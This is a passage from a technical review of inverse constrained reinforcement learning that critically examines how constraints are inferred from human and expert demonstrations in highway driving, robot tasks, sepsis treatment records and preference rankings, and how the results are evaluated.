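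Combining the speed and distance limits is a weaker test of learning several constraints than it sounds. With hard limits, a single cost function can cover both by equaling 1 whenever the car is too fast or too close, so the learner never has to work out that there are two rules. It would have to separate them if each had its own violation budget, for instance if a driver could follow too closely for five seconds per trip but could never speed.

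Part of the lost reward may come from the traffic. A car that must keep its distance can sometimes speed up to get away from the vehicle behind it, but the speed limit restricts this. Since the replayed vehicle will not slow down, the ego car may be unable to keep the required distance. The results do not separate this loss from the loss caused by a poorly inferred constraint.

### Learning from the drivers themselves

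Gaurav and colleagues used HighD as the survey's description suggests. Their demonstrations are 100 recorded trajectories from one HighD scenario, so the experts are the human drivers in the recordings.

| | Liu and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Informed agent | Human drivers |
| True limit | 40 m/s or 20 metres | Unknown |
| What the learner controls | Two actions per step | Acceleration only |
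| What the constraint may depend on | Any of 76 features | Speed and distance to the car ahead |
| How they judge the result | Violations and reward | Plots of the learned constraint |

Their method is meant for soft constraints. It keeps a collection $\Pi$ of all the policies it has trained so far and alternates between two steps. It first trains the policy that earns the most reward within the current constraint, and adds it to the collection. It then looks for a new cost function:

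$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the average discounted cost of policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The new cost function maximizes the lowest cost among the old policies while keeping the expert within budget. Any old policy that earned more reward than the expert therefore tends to go over budget, so the next round must produce a different one.

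Finding the lowest-cost policy each time is difficult, so in practice Gaurav and colleagues raise the average cost of a mixture of the old policies, which means their proof of convergence no longer applies. They also model expert behaviour and give less weight to trajectories that resemble it, which avoids conflicting updates. To keep the expert's cost from exceeding $\epsilon$, they subtract a penalty from the objective whenever it does.

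The learned limit depends largely on the budget. Suppose drivers spend an average of 2 seconds per trip within 20 metres of the car ahead and 5 seconds within 30 metres, and each second too close counts as 1 against the budget (ignoring the discount). The method can then forbid gaps below 20 metres if the budget is 2, and gaps below 30 metres if it is 5. With the larger budget, it will forbid the larger region because that penalises the old policies more. The same drivers thus appear to have a stricter limit when the budget allows them to break it more often. Gaurav and colleagues found the same effect in grid worlds, where larger budgets led to high penalties on more of the map.

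They argue that fixing the budget loses no generality, because doubling both the cost function and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. They acknowledge that this holds only if the cost can take any value, but their network's output cannot exceed 1. The budget therefore has to be right, and nobody knows what it is for human drivers.

The HighD experiments use a budget of 0.1 for expected discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99. A steady cost of 0.001 per step uses up this budget over a long trip, as does a full violation for one step at the start of one trip in ten. The method for soft constraints was therefore tested on an almost hard constraint.

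### Is the inferred gap right?

All three methods that Gaurav and colleagues compared learned to require a larger gap between vehicles at higher speeds, although neither of the benchmark's hidden limits does. At 20 m/s, they all put the smallest acceptable gap at roughly 60 to 80 metres. Near 40 m/s, Gaurav and colleagues' own method put it at 125 to 150 metres, while the other two, an imitation-learning baseline and the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, put it at 160 to 180 metres. These distances are between vehicle centres, so the space between two ordinary cars is a few metres less.

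There is no true limit to compare against, so Gaurav and colleagues judge the results by plotting each learned constraint against the combinations of speed and gap that the drivers actually used. The constraint learned by their method forbids fewer of these combinations than the others do. Unlike theirs, the others all forbid some very large gaps, which it would make no sense to call unsafe.

These checks are reasonable, but they mostly detect constraints that are too strict. A constraint that allowed everything would pass both, because it would forbid none of the drivers' behaviour.

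The learned gaps may well be too large. They amount to three or four seconds, about twice the usual recommendation, and some of the recorded drivers left smaller gaps. Liu and colleagues found that even an informed agent could not stay 60 metres from other cars in HighD traffic without often leaving the road. If most drivers there kept at least 125 metres at high speed, the traffic should have left more room.

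One explanation is that the recorded drivers seldom approached their limits. A driver may be 130 metres behind the next car simply because the road is quiet. The learner can treat this gap as caution only if the reward function, which the researchers wrote, implies that the driver would have gained something by closing it.

The evidence that the method works comes mainly from tasks with known limits. Gaurav and colleagues compared the learned and true costs in two grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks. The mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08 for their method, and between 0.11 and 0.27 for that of Anwar and colleagues. Since the true cost is always 0 or 1, a learner that was completely wrong about 8% of the places and right about the rest would have an error of 0.08. In these tasks, the demonstrations also came from trained agents whose budget the researchers knew. The highway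 tests have neither known limits nor demonstrations from such agents.

Gaurav and colleagues ran a similar experiment on lane changes, using 1,000 trajectories from ExiD, a set of recordings made around motorway entrances and exits. They kept only cases with no other vehicles around the car. The constraint could depend on the car's distance from the target lane and its sideways speed. Only their method found a rule they considered sensible, which mostly forbids moving away from the target lane.

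The researchers could recognise this rule as sensible because they already knew roughly what it should be. A learned rule about something less obvious, such as how much space to leave beside a swaying trailer, would be harder to judge. The experiment also removes the surrounding traffic, which is the main reason changing lanes is dangerous.

### Newer driving studies

Later work also learns from recorded traffic, but it does not necessarily include a hidden limit. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (2024) presents a method that scores possible trajectories with a learned reward and a learned constraint. One of its datasets covers congested, stop-and-go motorway traffic. The training labels for the constraint mark collisions, leaving the map and getting stuck, so the designers defined in advance what counts as unacceptable.

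The evaluation measures outcomes such as collisions and progress towards the destination. In two of the experiments with a collision constraint, the car reached its destination without a collision in 67% and 69% of scenarios, and collided in 23% and 31%. Counting collisions doesn't require knowing what gap a driver meant to keep, so the evaluation is a useful test of driving, but it doesn't measure whether the learned constraint matches the drivers' own.

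In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) report a violation rate of 0.0% for constraints learned from human driving. They trained their system on one set of recordings and tested it on three, including HighD. The system learns a cost $\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})$ for each change from one state to the next. Unlike with the feasibility function in earlier sections, a low value means the change looks like something a human driver would do. A planner then searches for a trajectory on which the cost never exceeds 0.05.

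The violation rate is the share of steps on which this same learned cost exceeds its threshold. A planner that keeps the cost within the threshold will therefore score zero, even if the cost doesn't describe what drivers avoid. Geng and colleagues give the planner the limits that an engineer could most easily check, rather than learning them. These are a minimum gap of 10 metres to the car ahead and a top speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), which is less than half the average speed in HighD.

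There is also a problem with the training objective as they print it. They model the probability of a change of state as proportional to $e^{-\phi}$, and then write the log-likelihood of the recorded data as

$$-\sum_{(s_t,s_{t+1})\in\mathcal{D}}\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})+\text{constant}.$$

The last term contains the normalising term, which depends on $\phi$, so it is not really a constant. As in the maximum-entropy methods, the normalising term raises the cost of behaviour that the experts did not show. If a program treated the last term as fixed, the best solution would be a cost of zero everywhere, which forbids nothing.

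## What changes when people give the demonstrations?

A trained agent pursues the reward its designers gave it, but a person may pursue something else, act differently from one day to the next, and be hampered by the controls. In the highway recordings, nobody knows which constraints the drivers had in mind, so a few researchers have collected human demonstrations in settings where they know the constraint.

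### Walking around an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square, turned each walk into a path through this grid, and ran their algorithm, which adds forbidden cells one at a time.

The algorithm needs a reward, but the reward a walker is maximising is unknown. Scobee and Sastry therefore estimated it from recordings of people doing the same task with no obstacle. They used maximum-entropy IRL to fit a reward based on distance, then looked for constraints that would explain how the walks changed once the obstacle was there. Most ICRL tests instead assume the reward is known. Scobee and Sastry's approach is seldom possible, because it needs recordings of people acting without the constraint. For example, nobody has recordings of motorway drivers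 who aren't trying to avoid hitting the car ahead.

The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three free cells as part of it. The missed cells matter little for this walk, because the cells it found already make a path through the others unlikely. A lower stopping threshold would have found the missed cells, at the risk of marking more free ones. Scobee and Sastry checked the result by drawing the inferred cells over the obstacle's known outline, but they gave no overlap score and did not have a robot use the map.

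Even a perfect algorithm might not recover the obstacle's outline exactly. A person's shoulders are wider than one of these cells, so if a recording tracks a single point on the body, that point never enters a strip of free floor around the obstacle, and the strip looks the same as the obstacle in the data. The effect of momentum that Qadri and colleagues describe should add little to this error, because a walker can stop within a step or two.

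### Keyboard demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros wanted human demonstrations for Safety-Gymnasium, the collection of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs. They knew of no public set, so they recorded their own, with a person steering the robot by keyboard. They chose four tasks:

- Point Goal, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among obstacles.
- Point Circle, in which it earns reward for circling but has to stay inside boundaries.
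- Car Button, in which a car-like robot has to reach the right button.
- Car Push, in which the car has to push an object to a goal.

Each learner received 40 demonstrations per task and the task reward, but not the cost. One baseline, a pure imitation method, ignored the task reward. After training, each method ran 40 evaluation episodes, and the procedure was repeated with three random seeds.

The human demonstrations had an average cost of 0.00 on every task. Papadopoulos and Vouros later collected 320 demonstrations on two of the tasks, and the average cost was still 0.00. The demonstrator either was extremely careful or could redo attempts that went wrong. In that respect, these recordings are as clean as the benchmark's filtered ones, and they don't show how a learner copes with ordinary human mistakes.

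### How SafeQIL values unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, a method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, changes the Q-value instead of reconstructing the constraint. The Q-value is the total future reward an agent expects after taking an action in a state.

A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state is one the human would visit. Unlike the feasibility function in other methods, it looks only at the state, not the action. SafeQIL then replaces the task reward $r(s,a)$ with a mixture:

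$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

If the task reward is 1, a step yields 0.89 where $\phi$ is 0.9, 0.15 where it is 0.5, and −1.97 where it is 0.1. A robot that strays into a place where $\phi$ is 0.1 and stays there for five steps collects about −9.9. If it returns after one step to a familiar place where $\phi$ is 0.9, it collects about 1.6 over the same five steps. Returning therefore has a higher Q-value than staying, even though no demonstration shows the robot doing so.

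The second part of the method is a ceiling. A neural network can badly overestimate the value of states for which it has little data. For each unfamiliar state, SafeQIL looks up the most similar demonstrated state $s^*$, where the human took action $a^*$ and then went on to state $s'$ and action $a'$. It computes

$$\hat Q=r(s^*,a^*)+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

and penalises the network by $\big(\max(Q,\hat Q)-\hat Q\big)^2$. If the human's action was worth 10 and the network values the unfamiliar one at 14, the penalty is 16. If the network values it at 7, there is no penalty. The penalty counts for more the less familiar the state is.

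The printed formula for finding the similar state picks the one with the lowest cosine similarity, meaning the least similar state. This is presumably a misprint. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure, because it compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their magnitudes.

Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of the method one at a time on Point Goal. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45 and the reward fell from 5.3 to 1.1. The evidence for the ceiling is weaker. Without it, the average cost was slightly lower, at 29, but varied much more between seeds (a spread of 14 instead of 3). With only three seeds, that difference in spread could easily be chance.

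### Results on the four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with VICRL and MECL, and ran MECL with two sets of training settings. SAC-GAIL is the imitation method, which rewards the robot only for resembling the human. SAC and PPO ran with no constraint. SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL build on SAC, and the other two on PPO. The average costs per episode were:

| Method | Point Goal | Point Circle | Car Button | Car Push |
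| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeQIL | 34 ± 3 | 29 ± 8 | 70 ± 73 | 57 ± 30 |
| MECL, own settings | 63 ± 10 | 178 ± 7 | 222 ± 174 | 203 ± 37 |
| MECL, VICRL's settings | 43 ± 35 | 34 ± 17 | 146 ± 24 | 179 ± 61 |
| VICRL | 63 ± 11 | 5 ± 1 | 35 ± 23 | 56 ± 71 |
| SAC-GAIL | 45 ± 19 | 34 ± 28 | 98 ± 82 | 88 ± 11 |
| SAC | 49 ± 2 | 392 ± 4 | 299 ± 21 | 245 ± 29 |
| PPO, MECL's settings | 61 ± 8 | 250 ± 218 | 460 ± 7 | 317 ± 53 |
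| PPO, VICRL's settings | 57 ± 2 | 409 ± 3 | 432 ± 40 | 239 ± 23 |
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rewards were:

| Method | Point Goal | Point Circle | Car Button | Car Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 | 27.1 | −3.8 | −0.6 |
| MECL, own settings | 23.2 | 28.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MECL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 | 8.2 | −15.8 | 1.2 |
| VICRL | 21.9 | 26.3 | −14.1 | −9.1 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
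| SAC | 27.5 | 58.8 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| PPO, MECL's settings | 23.6 | 43.2 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| PPO, VICRL's settings | 26.7 | 32.6 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Human | 11.4 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than MECL on every task. On Point Goal, SafeQIL had the lowest cost of any method, but less than half the human's reward. VICRL did better than SafeQIL on Point Circle, with about the same reward and less than a fifth of the cost. On Car Button, VICRL had half of SafeQIL's cost but much less reward. On Car Push, SAC-GAIL had slightly more reward than SafeQIL but a higher cost.

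None of these results is close to the human's record. Of the 20 results for the five methods that learn from demonstrations, only VICRL's on Point Circle would meet the *CRAX* limit of 25 per episode.

On Point Goal, MECL with its own settings and VICRL behaved much like PPO with no constraint, so they seem to have inferred almost nothing. On the other three tasks, both had lower average costs than PPO with the same settings. Papadopoulos and Vouros compare every method with SAC, and that comparison obscures some of this improvement.

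The winner on each task is the method with the highest ratio of percentage fall in cost to percentage fall in reward, both relative to SAC. SafeQIL wins Point Goal with 30.4/80.8, or 0.38. But a robot that earned no reward and incurred no cost would score 1, which beats SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. The human on Car Push would score −0.25, because earning more reward than SAC counts as a negative fall.

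They also tuned the methods to improve this trade-off, which depends on the hidden cost. For each task, they chose a separate value of one training setting for SafeQIL and a separate penalty on large constraints for MECL and VICRL. An engineer who didn't know the true constraint couldn't tune a method this way, so all of these results are probably better than the methods would achieve in practice.

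### When the human is better than the learner

On Point Goal, SAC earned more than twice as much reward as the human, so ICRL has the reward gap it relies on. On Car Push, the human earned 7.5 and no algorithm earned more than 1.5, even without a constraint. On Car Button, the human also earned more than PPO, the algorithm that MECL and VICRL use.

When the learner is this much worse at the task, a difference between its behaviour and the human's is poor evidence of a constraint. The car may scrape along an obstacle because it can't steer well, not because the obstacle lies on a high-reward route that the human avoided. MECL would still lower the feasibility of those states, along with any harmless states where the car tends to end up through poor steering. This may partly explain why VICRL's reward collapsed on both car tasks.

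Human demonstrations can mislead in the opposite direction when the controls limit what the person can do. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joystick that moves a robot arm only within a plane, although the arm can move in more dimensions. The person has to switch modes and complete the movement in segments. An ICRL learner trained on these recordings might infer that diagonal movements are forbidden.

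Their method uses the demonstrations only to learn how close each state is to finishing the task, and leaves the robot free to find its own route. On a real WidowX arm, it finished the task in 12 seconds, ten times as fast as behaviour cloning. Letting the robot choose its route would be dangerous if the person had taken a detour for safety and not because of the joystick. The recordings look alike in both cases, so somebody has to know which limits come from the joystick.

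### More demonstrations, no better results

Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, and report that nearly all the methods generally got worse with more data. On Point Goal, SafeQIL's average cost went from 34 with 40 demonstrations to 30, 34 and 44. On Car Push, it went from 57 to 58, 100 and 77. One exception was SafeQIL on Point Goal with 160 demonstrations, which earned twice as much reward as with 40 at the same cost.

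They suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed. They collected the larger sets over several days, and a person may go left around an obstacle on Monday and right on Thursday. A learner that sees only the current state has two conflicting examples for the same state. The demonstrator's rewards fit this explanation. On Car Push, the average reward rose from 7.5 for the first 40 demonstrations to 9.0 for all 320. If each average includes all the demonstrations collected up to that point, the last 160 averaged about 9.3, a quarter more than the first 40, so the person seems to have improved with practice.

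A direct test would draw 40 demonstrations at random from all the sessions. If the learners did worse with these than with the first 40, the cause would be the mixture of habits rather than the amount of data. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest giving the learner a memory of the recent past so it can infer which habit the person was following.

### Inferring a constraint from hospital records

In medicine there is often no true constraint to compare the inferred one with. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) studies the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, and cover each adult patient's first 72 hours, divided into four-hour steps. A state has 48 entries, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. An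 action is a pair of doses, one of intravenous fluid and one of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward depends on the SOFA score, which rises as a patient's organs fail.

An earlier reinforcement learning method, DDPG, recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the doctors. It changed the dose by more than 0.75 from one step to the next in 21% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the doctors. Fang and colleagues first wrote a limit themselves, with a penalty for vasopressor doses above 1 and for more than two litres of fluid in four hours. The resulting policy gave almost no vasopressor, with a highest dose of 0.0011. A limit of 1 doesn't explain doses that low, so the training method may be part of the reason.

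They then inferred a constraint with a network they call the Constraint Transformer. It uses the patient's history, because doctors give different doses to patients with the same current readings. The network assigns each step a cost and a weight that reflects how much the step matters.

The learner can't try out treatments on patients, so a second network, trained on the records, generates imaginary treatments. Fang and colleagues set this network to aim for a higher reward than the doctors achieved, and count the results as violations. The Constraint Transformer learns to give these a high cost and the real records a low one. This assumes that the doctors' treatment was the best possible, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the network generated a treatment that really was better, the method would label it unsafe.

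The inferred cost rose with the SOFA score and with lactate, another sign of severe sepsis. It also rose when blood pressure or heart rate left the normal range. Among patients whose data were not used in training, those with higher inferred costs died more often. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions.

But a cost that only measured how ill a patient was would produce the same results, because very ill patients have high SOFA scores and die more often even with perfect treatment. The conclusion also conflicts with the assumption used to train the network, which was that the doctors' decisions were the best possible. If they were, differences in their quality can't explain who died.

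### Survival as a stand-in for the constraint

To judge the final policy, Fang and colleagues take $N$ patients who survived and $N$ who died, then pick the $N$ patients for whom the doctor's dose was closest to the dose the policy recommends. The score $\omega$ is the share of survivors among them. A policy unrelated to survival would score about 50%.

For the two doses combined, DDPG scored 51.15% and the paper's best policy scored 60.00%, a gain of 8.85 points. Most of this gain came from replacing DDPG with a newer training method, the constrained decision transformer, which scored 58.90% without any constraint. Adding the inferred constraint raised the score by 1.1 points, less than the spread between seeds.

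Fang and colleagues also tried the inferred constraint with three other training methods. It had the highest combined score with two of them. With the third, it scored 54.5%, while a cost function that GPT-4 wrote from medical facts scored 57.9%. In this case, a written constraint apparently did just as well as the inferred one, at least by this measure.

A policy can score well on this measure for the wrong reason. Suppose 80 of 100 survivors received almost no vasopressor, compared with 40 of 100 patients who died, because doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients. A policy that never gives vasopressors would be closest to the 120 patients who received almost none. It would score about 67%, because 80 of them survived, even though it would leave patients in shock untreated. Fang and colleagues' best policy scored 65.2% on vasopressors, and its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom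 of what they describe as the typical range.

They count the low doses as a success because the policy never exceeded 0.75 or changed the dose suddenly. But the doctors who served as the experts went above 0.75 in 2.3% of cases. Some of those patients may have needed the higher dose, and a constraint inferred from the doctors should allow for that.

Other measures give conflicting results for the same policy. Fang and colleagues used two standard methods to estimate, from old records, how much reward each of ten policies would earn. Their own policy ranked first by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy being evaluated, but last by the doubly robust method, which combines such weights with a learned model of what would have happened.

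Its vasopressor doses also had a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 from the doctors', the largest of any policy. Fang and colleagues attribute this to caution, but a policy that gave no vasopressor differed by only 0.32. If the highest dose was 0.11, the difference can't have been more than 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11). The 1.13 and the 0.11 must come from different units or different versions of the policy, or one of them is wrong.

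### Constraints that a force sensor can confirm

A table stops a tool resting on it from moving down. A force sensor can detect this contact, so no designer has to record the constraint. *Teaching contact-rich tasks from visual demonstrations by constraint extraction* (Hegeler, Rozzi and colleagues, 2023) used constraints of this kind to teach a real robot to lay cables and use a rake.

People demonstrated the tasks on camera. The method sorts each recorded movement into phases with different types of contact, then fits a geometric constraint to each phase, such as staying on a surface. When the robot does the task, it detects contact from force and torque measurements and plans its next movements to suit the constraint that applies. Hegeler and colleagues report that the robot handled the changes of contact reliably. The sensor confirms contact but doesn't measure how accurately the method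 fitted the surface.

In *Inferring geometric constraints in human demonstrations*, Subramani, Zinn and Gleicher (2018) recorded both position and force with a pair of instrumented tongs, and could tell apart constraints such as a fixed point, rotation about an axis and movement within a plane. Force can distinguish movements that look the same from position alone. A hand that moves in a straight line may be pulling out a drawer or just going straight, but if the person pulls slightly sideways, a drawer's rails push back. This isn't ICRL, because no reward explains why the person moved as they did. The constraint is also a physical fact rather than a rule that the person chose to respect.

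The force from the rails is evidence about a direction in which the hand never moved. Most human rules exert no such force. For example, a driver who stays 20 metres behind a lorry would feel no physical resistance at 19 metres.

### Judging an inferred constraint

A learner can be judged against the obstacle on the floor, the simulator's hidden cost function or the survival of patients, and it can pass by one of these standards while failing by another.

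| Standard | What the researchers compare | What can mislead them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known obstacle | The inferred region with the real one | People also avoid free space nearby |
| Hidden cost | The policy's violations with the human's | The person may follow other rules too |
| Survival | The policy's doses with those survivors received | Illness affects both dose and survival |

The known obstacle gives the most direct check because each wrong cell is visible, but it doesn't show how a policy would use the map. The hidden cost shows this, but covers only the designers' rule. If the person at the keyboard also kept well away from obstacles for safety, a learner that inferred this wider margin would have understood the person correctly, yet it would earn less reward and get no credit for the margin. Survival matters more than either measure, but it depends on so much besides the constraint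 that a better score may be unrelated to what the learner inferred.

When there is no true constraint to compare against, a model can also be judged by its predictions. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) modelled the preferences and shoulder limits of three people, who each held one end of an object while a robot moved it. It tested how well each model predicted that person's arm movements. The models predicted well but differed from person to person. Good predictions don't prove the shoulder limits are right, since the preferences may account for most of the movement.

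Researchers could also test the stand-in measures in a simulator, where the true effect of each policy is known. They could rank several policies by $\omega$ without using the true effects, then check the ranking against those effects. Fang and colleagues mention DTR-Bench, a set of simulated treatment problems, as a place for further safety tests. The simulated doctors would have to give sicker patients higher doses, because that pattern is what makes $\omega$ doubtful.

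## What are learners still told, and what happens without it?

A standard test withholds the cost function but supplies most of the other facts about the problem. In the benchmark, the learner has this help:

| What the learner gets | Example | How it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true reward | The reward that the expert maximises | Any reward the expert passes up points to the constraint |
| The relevant quantity | The robot's position, the car's speed | The learner's inputs are enough to describe the limit exactly |
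| A fixed constraint | $x\ge-3$ in every episode | Every demonstration is evidence about the same limit |
| The cost budget | Close to zero | The learner knows how much violation to expect from the expert |

Some researchers also use the true violation rate to tune their methods, and this tuning is harder to detect in a published paper. An engineer who starts from recordings of real drivers may have none of this help.

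The benchmark's version of Half-Cheetah supplies 18 numbers, including the robot's horizontal position, which the usual 17-number version leaves out. Without the position, no function of the robot's state could describe a line at −3.

### Safe experts with unknown rewards

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, present an algorithm, CoCoRL, that does not need to know what each expert was trying to achieve. It needs several experts who were all safe under the same constraint, and a list of features, which are numbers that describe each step. For each expert's policy $\pi_i$, it estimates the feature expectations, meaning the average discounted total of each feature:

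$$\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This turns each expert into a single point. CoCoRL then builds the convex hull of the points, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. For a new task, it trains the policy that earns the most reward among those whose point stays inside the hull.

Such a policy is safe if the true constraint limits a weighted sum of the features, $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le\epsilon$. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the experts' points, with weights $w_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Therefore

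$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon=\epsilon .$$

The argument works for any $\mathbf{c}$ and $\epsilon$, so the learner doesn't need to know the cost function or the budget. The experts must be safe but don't have to be good at their tasks, whereas most ICRL methods rely on the expert earning nearly as much reward as the constraint allows.

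Suppose the two features are the average seconds per trip that a driver spends tailgating and speeding (ignoring $\gamma$), and the hidden constraint is that they add up to at most 10. Three safe drivers have the points (1, 1), (8, 2) and (2, 8). CoCoRL would judge four new policies as follows:

| Tailgating | Speeding | Truly safe? | Inside the hull? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
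| 9 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 8 | No | No |

The hull allows the policy at (5, 5) because it lies halfway between two of the drivers, although nobody drove like that. It excludes the policy at (9, 1), which is just as safe. It even excludes a driver who never tailgates or speeds, because the learner isn't told which direction is dangerous. An engineer who knew that both features were undesirable could add the point (0, 0) by hand.

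With only two drivers, the hull is a line segment between their points. In general, the hull has volume only if there are more experts than features. Lindner and colleagues handle flat hulls by building them in a space with fewer dimensions. They also drop redundant points to avoid numerical problems. The guarantee still holds because removing a point cannot enlarge the hull.

The guarantee fails if one expert is unsafe. A fourth driver at (12, 4) would stretch the hull to include (10, 3), which is over the limit. Errors in the estimated averages can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

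The features also have to suit the constraint. Position alone would not work for the line at −3, because a robot that spends half its time at −5 and half at 3 has an average position of −1. The designers would have to supply features such as the time spent beyond each of several lines, which tells the learner what kind of limit to look for. CoCoRL does not need the reward, but it depends more heavily on the choice of features.

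### Forbidden or merely disliked?

CoCoRL does not infer the experts' rewards. Methods that infer the reward along with the constraint must distinguish places an expert avoided because they were forbidden from places the expert avoided out of dislike. In their method for transferable constraints, Jang and colleagues did this partly by hand, by restricting what the task reward could depend on.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between experts instead. Suppose some hikers prefer grass and others prefer rocks. Each group's walks show that its favourite terrain is allowed, so the other group must be avoiding that terrain by choice. Water that both groups avoid may be forbidden.

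Their method, MOCI, assumes $K$ types of expert with different preferences but the same hard constraint $C$. If $\mathbf{f}(\tau)$ counts how often trajectory $\tau$ crosses each terrain, $\mathbf{w}_k$ contains the preferences of type $k$, and $p_k$ is that type's share of the experts, the probability of a permitted trajectory is

$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau)}}{Z(C,\mathbf{w}_k)} .$$

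MOCI does not know which type produced which demonstration, so it repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each demonstration is to come from each type.
2. Adjust each type's preferences until the model crosses each terrain about as often as that type's demonstrations do.
3. Forbid the unvisited cell that most improves the fit across all types, and continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

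Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a 6 by 6 grid with ten trajectories from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rock. MOCI found the forbidden water cells, but it also marked as forbidden several harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

It also assigned negative preferences to water, which shows how hard it is to tell from the demonstrations whether water is forbidden or only disliked. If every water cell is forbidden, no permitted trajectory crosses water, so the water preference doesn't affect the fit and could take any value. A strong enough dislike of water would also explain the demonstrations without a ban.

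On a 5 by 5 grid, MOCI had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method by McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the one by Anwar and colleagues. If each cell counts as either 0 or 1, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 means about six.

Separating experts into types does not seem to explain this lead. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, Shah and colleagues found an average error of 0.023 when MOCI assumed two types and 0.027 when it assumed one, but the errors varied by more than 0.03 between sets. Fitting a reward to the demonstrations at all may matter more, since both competing methods need a single known reward, and a group in which some experts prefer grass and others prefer rocks does not have one.

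MOCI must also be given the number of types in advance, and it can infer only hard constraints. Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as an application, since patients share clinical limits but differ in how they weigh survival against side effects. They have not tested this.

### Sorting trajectories instead of performing them

Demonstrations require a person who can operate the system, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey. It may be easier to watch what a robot does and judge it. A common model of such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

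$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)]}},$$

where $R$ is the score that the person implicitly gives a trajectory. A learner can work backwards from the judgements to the scores.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from trajectories that a person has sorted into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Sorting 180 trajectories into three equal groups yields 10,800 comparisons, because each trajectory ranks above every trajectory in a worse group. A trajectory's score $R$ is its average known reward per step minus unknown penalties for breaking constraints.

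Plain comparisons do not show how much worse one group is than another, so Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin $m$ from the preferred trajectory's lead. If that lead is 3 after scaling by $\beta$, the ordinary model already gives the preference a probability of 0.95, and training changes the penalties little. With a margin of 2.9, the probability is only 0.52, and the learner can improve the fit by raising the penalty for the worse trajectory.

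Their algorithm, PBICRL, proposes random changes to the constraint and usually keeps those that fit the judgements better. It tests each proposal without training a policy. On Half-Cheetah it took 55 minutes, compared with 5.7 hours for the method by Gaurav and colleagues.

PBICRL was also far more accurate than the other method. On Half-Cheetah, where the hidden limit stopped the robot from running forward past 8, the mean squared error was 0.073 for PBICRL and 69.7 for the other method. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.3 and 8.4, so the other method put the limit near the robot's starting point. The results on Ant, with a limit at 10, were similar.

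The two methods received different inputs, however. PBICRL received 100 good trajectories and 100 that broke the limit, labelled as such, while the other method received 200 that were supposed to be good, some of which broke the limit. Labelled trajectories on both sides of a limit make it much easier to locate. PBICRL also received the form of the constraint, a single limit on forward position.

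Papadimitriou and Brown's method needs examples of violations instead of assuming a good expert. These are easy to generate in a simulator, but collecting a hundred examples of motorists driving too close in heavy rain would put those motorists at risk. The method must still be given the known part of the reward, but it does not need a budget because it treats each constraint as a fixed penalty. An agent that uses this penalty may break the rule when a new task offers enough reward for doing so.

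### Learning the budget from labels

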